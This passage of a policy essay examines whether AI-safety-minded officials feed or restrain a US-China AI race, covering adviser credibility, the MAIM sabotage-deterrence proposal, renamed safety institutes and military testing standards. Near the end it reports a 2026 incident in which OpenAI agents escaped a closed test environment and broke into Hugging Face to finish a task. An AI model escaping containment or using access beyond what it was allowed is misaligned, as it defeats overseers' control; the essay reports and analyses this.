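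The probability that the claim is true and the hawk says yes is 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.285. The probability that it is false and he says yes is 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. If he says yes, the senator should therefore put the chance that the claim is true at 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or about 37 percent. For the expert, the two probabilities are 0.18 and 0.14, which gives about 56 percent. The same method works when either of them says no.

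| | Hawk | Safety-minded expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying yes | 78% | 32% |
| Senator's belief after a yes | 37% | 56% |
| Senator's belief after a no | 7% | 18% |

An official's reputation therefore adds most weight to advice that goes against it, as when a cautious official says America must race or a hawk calls for restraint. Safety-minded officials are less likely to calm the race by arguing against it, because Washington expects that argument from them, and they could strengthen the race by endorsing it even occasionally.

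But they wouldn't necessarily make the race more likely overall. The expert says no about twice as often as yes. Averaged over both answers, the senator's belief stays at 30 percent, as it always will if the senator judges her adviser's habits correctly. The advice does change how often her belief crosses the point at which she would act.

Suppose the senator would vote for a government AGI project only if she thought the chance that America must race was above 50 percent. Her estimate starts at 30 percent, so she would vote against it. The hawk could never change her vote, since his yes raises her estimate only to 37 percent, but the expert would change it 32 percent of the time. For this senator, consulting the expert makes the race more likely.

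Now suppose she would vote for the project at anything above 20 percent. She starts as a supporter, but a no from either adviser would change her mind. The expert would say no 68 percent of the time and the hawk about 22 percent, so the same expert would now do more than the hawk to prevent a race.

Congress never funded the commission's AGI project, so most members may resemble the reluctant senator on that question. More of them may resemble the eager senator on measures that already have wide support, such as keeping some advanced chips from China. A safety-minded insider could therefore amplify the race most by backing measures with the fewest supporters, and temper it most when working on measures that many members already support.

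The example also depends on what people expect safety-minded experts to say. Listeners may expect such an expert to oppose a race, but not to deny that AGI is coming, because someone who has spent years worrying about superintelligence probably believes it is possible. When asked whether AGI is coming, she is in the same position as the hawk, because listeners already expect her to say yes. Her yes should therefore count for less than a well-known skeptic's. Critics who say that these officials lend credibility to AGI need to explain why politicians would overlook this.

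An official's reputation for caution can also fade. If a safety-minded official often says that America must race, her colleagues will stop being surprised by it. They will then learn less when she supports racing and more when she opposes it. An official whom Cohn's process had turned into a hawk could therefore argue for restraint more persuasively, if she still wanted to.

### Do listeners really reason this way?

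Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for toughness can make peace more easily than a dove can. Americans were more willing to support reconciliation with an enemy when a hawkish president pursued it. They had more confidence in the policy and tended to see the hawk as a moderate. Elizabeth Saunders (2018) applied similar reasoning to advisers. A dovish adviser who backs a war can help a president win support for it, because people would have expected the adviser to object.

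People may also give weight to a speaker's career for reasons unrelated to surprise. Jost and Kertzer found in *Armies and Influence* that the American public defers more to members of the foreign policy elite who have military backgrounds, even on non-military issues. A retired general who worried about AI might therefore persuade more people than an AI researcher who had spent a year at the Pentagon, although the researcher would know more about AI.

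Evidence from the Cold War meetings supports the theory less. Jost and colleagues note that advisers have a reason to argue "against type," since a hawk who opposes a war may be more convincing than a dove who does. But on average, hawks gave hawkish advice and doves gave dovish advice. The effect of advisers' views also didn't depend significantly on how far those views were from the president's. A president who reasoned like Calvert's leader would have paid special attention when an adviser argued against type, but such cases may have been too rare to affect the average.

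If they are rare for AI as well, arguments about them will rest on a few prominent cases, such as Jason Matheny's support for export controls on chipmaking equipment. It isn't clear that even his support surprised anyone. The members of Congress who heard him would have been surprised only if they knew about his work on existential risk and thought it made him unlikely to favor controls.

### How far do the findings carry over to AI?

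The historical evidence comes mostly from the United States during the Cold War. Eisenhower accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions that Jost and colleagues studied, partly because he held so many formal meetings. Their results were generally consistent when they left out decisions about the Soviet Union, so the findings aren't only about that rivalry. At MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer presented newer research on nearly 700,000 pages of records, but they still come from the first four decades of the National Security Council.

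The president also had more control over the Cold War decisions. He could decide whether to blockade Cuba, so an adviser who persuaded him changed what happened. The speed of AI development depends largely on companies, so an official could persuade the president without slowing any of them down. The Cold War decisions most like those in an AI race were whether to raise military spending or speed up weapons tests. But Jost and colleagues group these with threats and uses of force, so their main results don't show whether advisers had as much influence over an arms race as over a crisis.

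Their findings also apply best where advisers can reach the leader, disagree without fear and expect to be heard. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, similarly argues that officials' influence depends on how centralized decisions are and how leaders choose their staff. If a president takes his advice from company heads, an official who drafts his AI policy may have little effect, whatever her views. Most safety-minded insiders never attend a meeting with the president. A few mid-level officials appear in the Cold War records, but only because someone had invited them to the meetings.

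The survey experiments have a different weakness, in that their respondents were members of the public answering questions about war and peace, which most people have opinions on. A small number of officials and legislators usually make the decisions about chips and AI testing, and they know one another's records and have their own reasons to listen or not.

The best test would be to apply the same method to meetings about AI, looking at how much safety-minded officials spoke, what they recommended and whether the president acted differently when they were absent. But Jost and colleagues published their study 36 years after the last meeting in it. If researchers have to wait as long to study the Biden administration's meetings about chips, they couldn't publish until the late 2050s.

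## Can AI danger be argued as a security threat without feeding the race?

A safety-minded official could talk about deterrence and sabotage as her colleagues do, but define the threat as any AI that nobody can control, including an American one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is an ambitious attempt to make this argument.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 warning about extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, so he now arguably counts as a safety-minded insider, though he became one late. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, and only six weeks earlier he had bought a newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win the AI war.

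### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument starts from the danger that the owner of a superintelligence might dominate every other country or lose control of the system. Either could follow from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A Chinese leader who believes this has to fear an American project whether or not the Americans keep control of what they build.

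Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that China would notice the project and might attack. But their alternative relies less on trust, because each government would hold back knowing that the other would sabotage any bid for dominance.

The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose American spies learn that a Chinese company is about to begin an intelligence recursion. The United States could secretly corrupt the company's training data, then have hackers shut off the cooling in its data center. If the work continued, the United States could threaten to bomb the data center. China could do the same to an American company. Hendrycks and colleagues claim this is already the situation, since large data centers are easy to find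 and hard to protect.

They also propose ways to keep the threats from ending in war. Governments would tell one another what would provoke them and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only missiles could stop them. Eventually they could inspect one another's data centers, perhaps with AI systems that check for forbidden work without revealing other secrets.

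In the rest of the strategy, governments would track AI chips and guard model weights to keep both away from terrorists. They would also compete with one another. The United States would make more advanced chips at home, in case China attacked Taiwan, and would secure its own supply of drones.

### Would the threat work?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of the scheme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that it would deter a determined government, because the government would lose about as much by giving up its program as by having a rival destroy it.

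Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and giving up at 0, and would lose data centers worth 10 if a rival sabotaged the project. If the chance of sabotage is *s*, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 100 − 110*s*. That is more than 0 unless *s* is above about 91 percent. To deter the government, the rival has to make successful sabotage almost certain or threaten a greater loss. If the government would lose 100 instead of 10, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. But a rival that threatens so much damage is close to threatening war.

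Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage would help even if the threatened government went ahead, since it would have to spend money on defenses and might choose less dangerous methods. They add that a race to superintelligence would invite sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race, but it doesn't show that MAIM would reduce those dangers.

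A rival also has to know which activity would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the intelligence recursion as that activity. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the power grid.

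But a recursion would be hard to recognize from outside, because a data center looks much the same from space whether people or AIs are designing the experiments inside it. Chinese officers who had to guess might attack an ordinary American training run, or miss a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, and hope inspections would help. The countries would then need to cooperate before they could safely rely on the deterrent.

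Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons isn't reassuring. Those efforts included computer sabotage around 2010 and air strikes in June 2025, three months before they wrote. In 2026 American forces fought Iran again. The two countries had many other quarrels, so this doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war. But China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

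### Which parts would Washington adopt?

*Against racing to AGI* doesn't count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both countries down. But it warns that if companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. This puts MAIM in tension with the advice to guard model weights, because security that keeps out terrorists will also keep out some Chinese saboteurs.

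An official who presented the whole strategy to her superiors would warn them that China might attack first if they sought dominance. That reason for restraint doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, and it would temper the race. But she would also tell them that superintelligence could decide the fate of nations, and recommend preparing attacks on Chinese data centers, restricting chips and buying drones, which would amplify the race.

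Her superiors would probably adopt the parts they already wanted, such as buying drones. The Pentagon's request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields them, rose from $225 million for 2026 to $55 billion for 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Nothing suggests that *Superintelligence Strategy* caused the increase. But a president seems much less likely to tell voters that Beijing may have good reason to sabotage an American company, a premise he would have to accept under MAIM.

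The strategy's supporters also use the language of competition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends it as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership" as well as a beneficial future for the world, so a senator could support it for the sake of U.S. leadership alone.

MAIM also risks making an attack easier to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to become more accepting of sabotage when a rival is building superintelligence. This is a severe case of Huysmans's dilemma, that writing about a threat can help create it. Officers who study MAIM to prevent a war may also learn to see a data center as a legitimate target.

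### Did new names protect the safety institutes?

Officials can also try to protect safety work by giving it a name that security-minded politicians like. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

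Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the government's defense laboratory. It kept testing advanced models and studying how people might lose control of them, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change therefore mainly hurt people who worried about discrimination, rather than those who feared catastrophe.

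In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leaving both "safety" and "security" out of the name. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and its tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new jobs were to examine Chinese models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and to defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

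In September 2025 CAISI reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones. By May 2026 the Pentagon was using this kind of test to measure the American lead over China. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the United States was six to twelve months ahead. The Cipher Brief reports him adding that "our lead had increased by a few months" in the latest evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI is part of that institute and almost certainly did the evaluation.

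Michael used the growing lead to argue for staying ahead on chips, power, innovation and investment. Aschenbrenner had hoped a lead would be used to take more time over safety. Accurate testing can correct exaggerated fears of China, but officials could then either slow down for safety or keep racing.

It is unclear whether the new names saved either institute. The British government showed no sign of wanting to close its institute. The American one was in more danger because Trump had revoked the Biden order that gave it much of its work, but it survived, and his AI Action Plan gave it more testing to do. The new name may have helped, but the administration also wanted somebody to test Chinese models and might have kept the institute for that under any name. Memos from Lutnick's staff could settle this if they showed that officials planned to close the institute and dropped the plan once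 they agreed on the new name.

### Does talk of catastrophe lower military standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make nearly the opposite complaint. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies and safety organizations have used the supposed race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to replace tested engineering methods with vaguer ones. On this view, safety-minded people can do harm without mentioning China if they change what the military means by "safe".

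Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. He first asked how much risk the public would accept, then whether a machine met that limit. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought engineers should measure the risk and elected governments should decide how much was acceptable.

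Engineers who design critical equipment still work to numerical limits. At the strictest level in the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Its makers write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AI companies have borrowed the term for claims about a model's behavior, such as that it won't try to undermine its developers' safety measures. Such a claim may be worth testing, but it doesn't include a failure rate, and a commander couldn't learn from it how often the model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

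This criticism of the methods is strong, but Khlaaf and West have weaker evidence that the methods have changed American military practice. That evidence comes mainly from Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate and use models like ChatGPT. They say it tested general capabilities instead of using established military procedures, and that it ended with a new office devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation". They don't identify a system that the Pentagon approved after Lima and would have rejected before. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", so at least one senior official was still taking the older, more cautious approach.

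Khlaaf and West also don't show that anybody at the Pentagon loosened a standard because of existential risk. They cite Vance's remark about hand-wringing, but he was dismissing worries about safety. They argue that because of talk about alignment, the word "safety" no longer refers to reliable machinery, which makes safety easy to dismiss. This is plausible, and Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment" is a better example than any they give. An officer might accept imperfect alignment in a weapon more readily than a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong building.

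A simpler explanation for weak testing is also possible, which is that the Pentagon has too few testers to test well under any definition of safety. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of its main independent test office roughly in half and allowed seven days to do it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), in War on the Rocks, reports that the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programs. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that an office created in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

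Hamza Chaudhry, one of the writers who criticized the cuts, has worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. So at least some people who share the fears that Khlaaf and West distrust want the Pentagon to test more carefully. The other half of Khlaaf and West's argument, about race talk, is better supported, since Hegseth has said outright that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

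Their remedy could be useful to a safety-minded insider. She could ask how often a system fails, who decided that rate was acceptable, and what happens when it fails. A general can see why an unreliable weapon is dangerous without any mention of China. But failure rates are harder to calculate for a general-purpose AI, which might break out of its test and attack something nobody had thought about, than for a machine with a definite job.

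### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* says the agents used what they found there to complete a task they couldn't otherwise solve.

An American company had lost control of its own agents, and the incident could be explained without mentioning China. This made it a very clear example for any insider who wanted to show that AI itself was the danger.

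Two months later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, and according to Népszava so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All four lead companies that might benefit if a slowdown held back newer competitors, though it would also slow their own products.

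Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, was unmoved by the essay. Politico later quoted him as saying that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the country's most important tasks, for military and economic reasons. He called it a race the United States could not lose.

Meink had taken the same position long before the Hugging Face break-in. In his April foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, he wrote, "The way forward is clear: we must accelerate." In a September speech, he described plans for at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032 and for special forces to have thousands of autonomous attack weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. An official with those plans would find it awkward to call for a pause, whatever he thought about runaway AI.

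When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, addressed the risk at an event on September 23, he turned a question about whether people could control AI into one about whether America would stay ahead. He said that adopting any technology carries risks, but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* also quotes him on the need to maintain American dominance.

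His objection applies to only part of what Amodei proposed. A joint slowdown by American companies would be unilateral if Chinese companies carried on. But evaluators inside the companies needn't slow them much, and an agreement between countries wouldn't be unilateral. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. Sanders had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause.

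Stanley had reasons other than China to keep going. Graham (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week. Stanley said that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform. An office is unlikely to welcome a slowdown right after such a success.

Trump was less consistent than his officials. He called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy". But *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) reports that two days before Stanley's remarks, Trump proposed a body that would help AI grow while "looking for BAD". He at least accepted that the danger might be in the AI, though he gave the same body the job of promoting it.

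### Who argued for restraint?

People in the military had urged caution before the break-in, but mostly about a different danger. In May, Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) described disagreement over how quickly to use AI in combat. The same week, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI and to keep making their own decisions (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). An officer could take this advice and still want the United States to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible.

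Michael's testimony that month came closer to the fears of AI safety researchers, who have long worried about models without guardrails. He warned that Chinese companies were cheaply copying American models and removing their guardrails, which could make the models usable as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. But he blamed Chinese copying, and his answer was for America to stay ahead. That answer would have been harder to give about Hugging Face, where no foreign company was involved.

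Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, came closest to treating AI itself as the threat. He argued that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages computer systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organization. He said the Pentagon could be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided this responsibility. His argument uses the language of security, but to present the armed forces as needing protection from AI instead of as using it to win a contest. It also gives officers a selfish reason to care, which may persuade them more than an appeal to humanity.

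Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate legislation on reviewing AI systems and keeping human judgment in their decisions. But he, Blumenthal and Sanders were elected politicians from outside the president's party. A safety-minded analyst at the Pentagon couldn't have said the same in public without risking her job, so her silence would be little evidence of what she thought.

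Former officials have more freedom, and some used it on Anthropic's behalf. In October, 17 of them from both parties asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its decision in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports their warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". That is a sensible argument for a court, but it's about the government's power over its suppliers and would apply equally to a company that had nothing to do with AI.

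The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September is the best sign that the government took the danger seriously. The official who did most to arrange it worked at the Treasury, not the Pentagon.

Still, given their timing, the officials' statements may not fully reflect what they believed. Stanley spoke hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States. If he had said that America should slow down regardless, Trump would have had less to offer in negotiations. Stanley and Meink may have been more worried about AI than they sounded, but they chose to tell the public, and Beijing, that the United States had to win.
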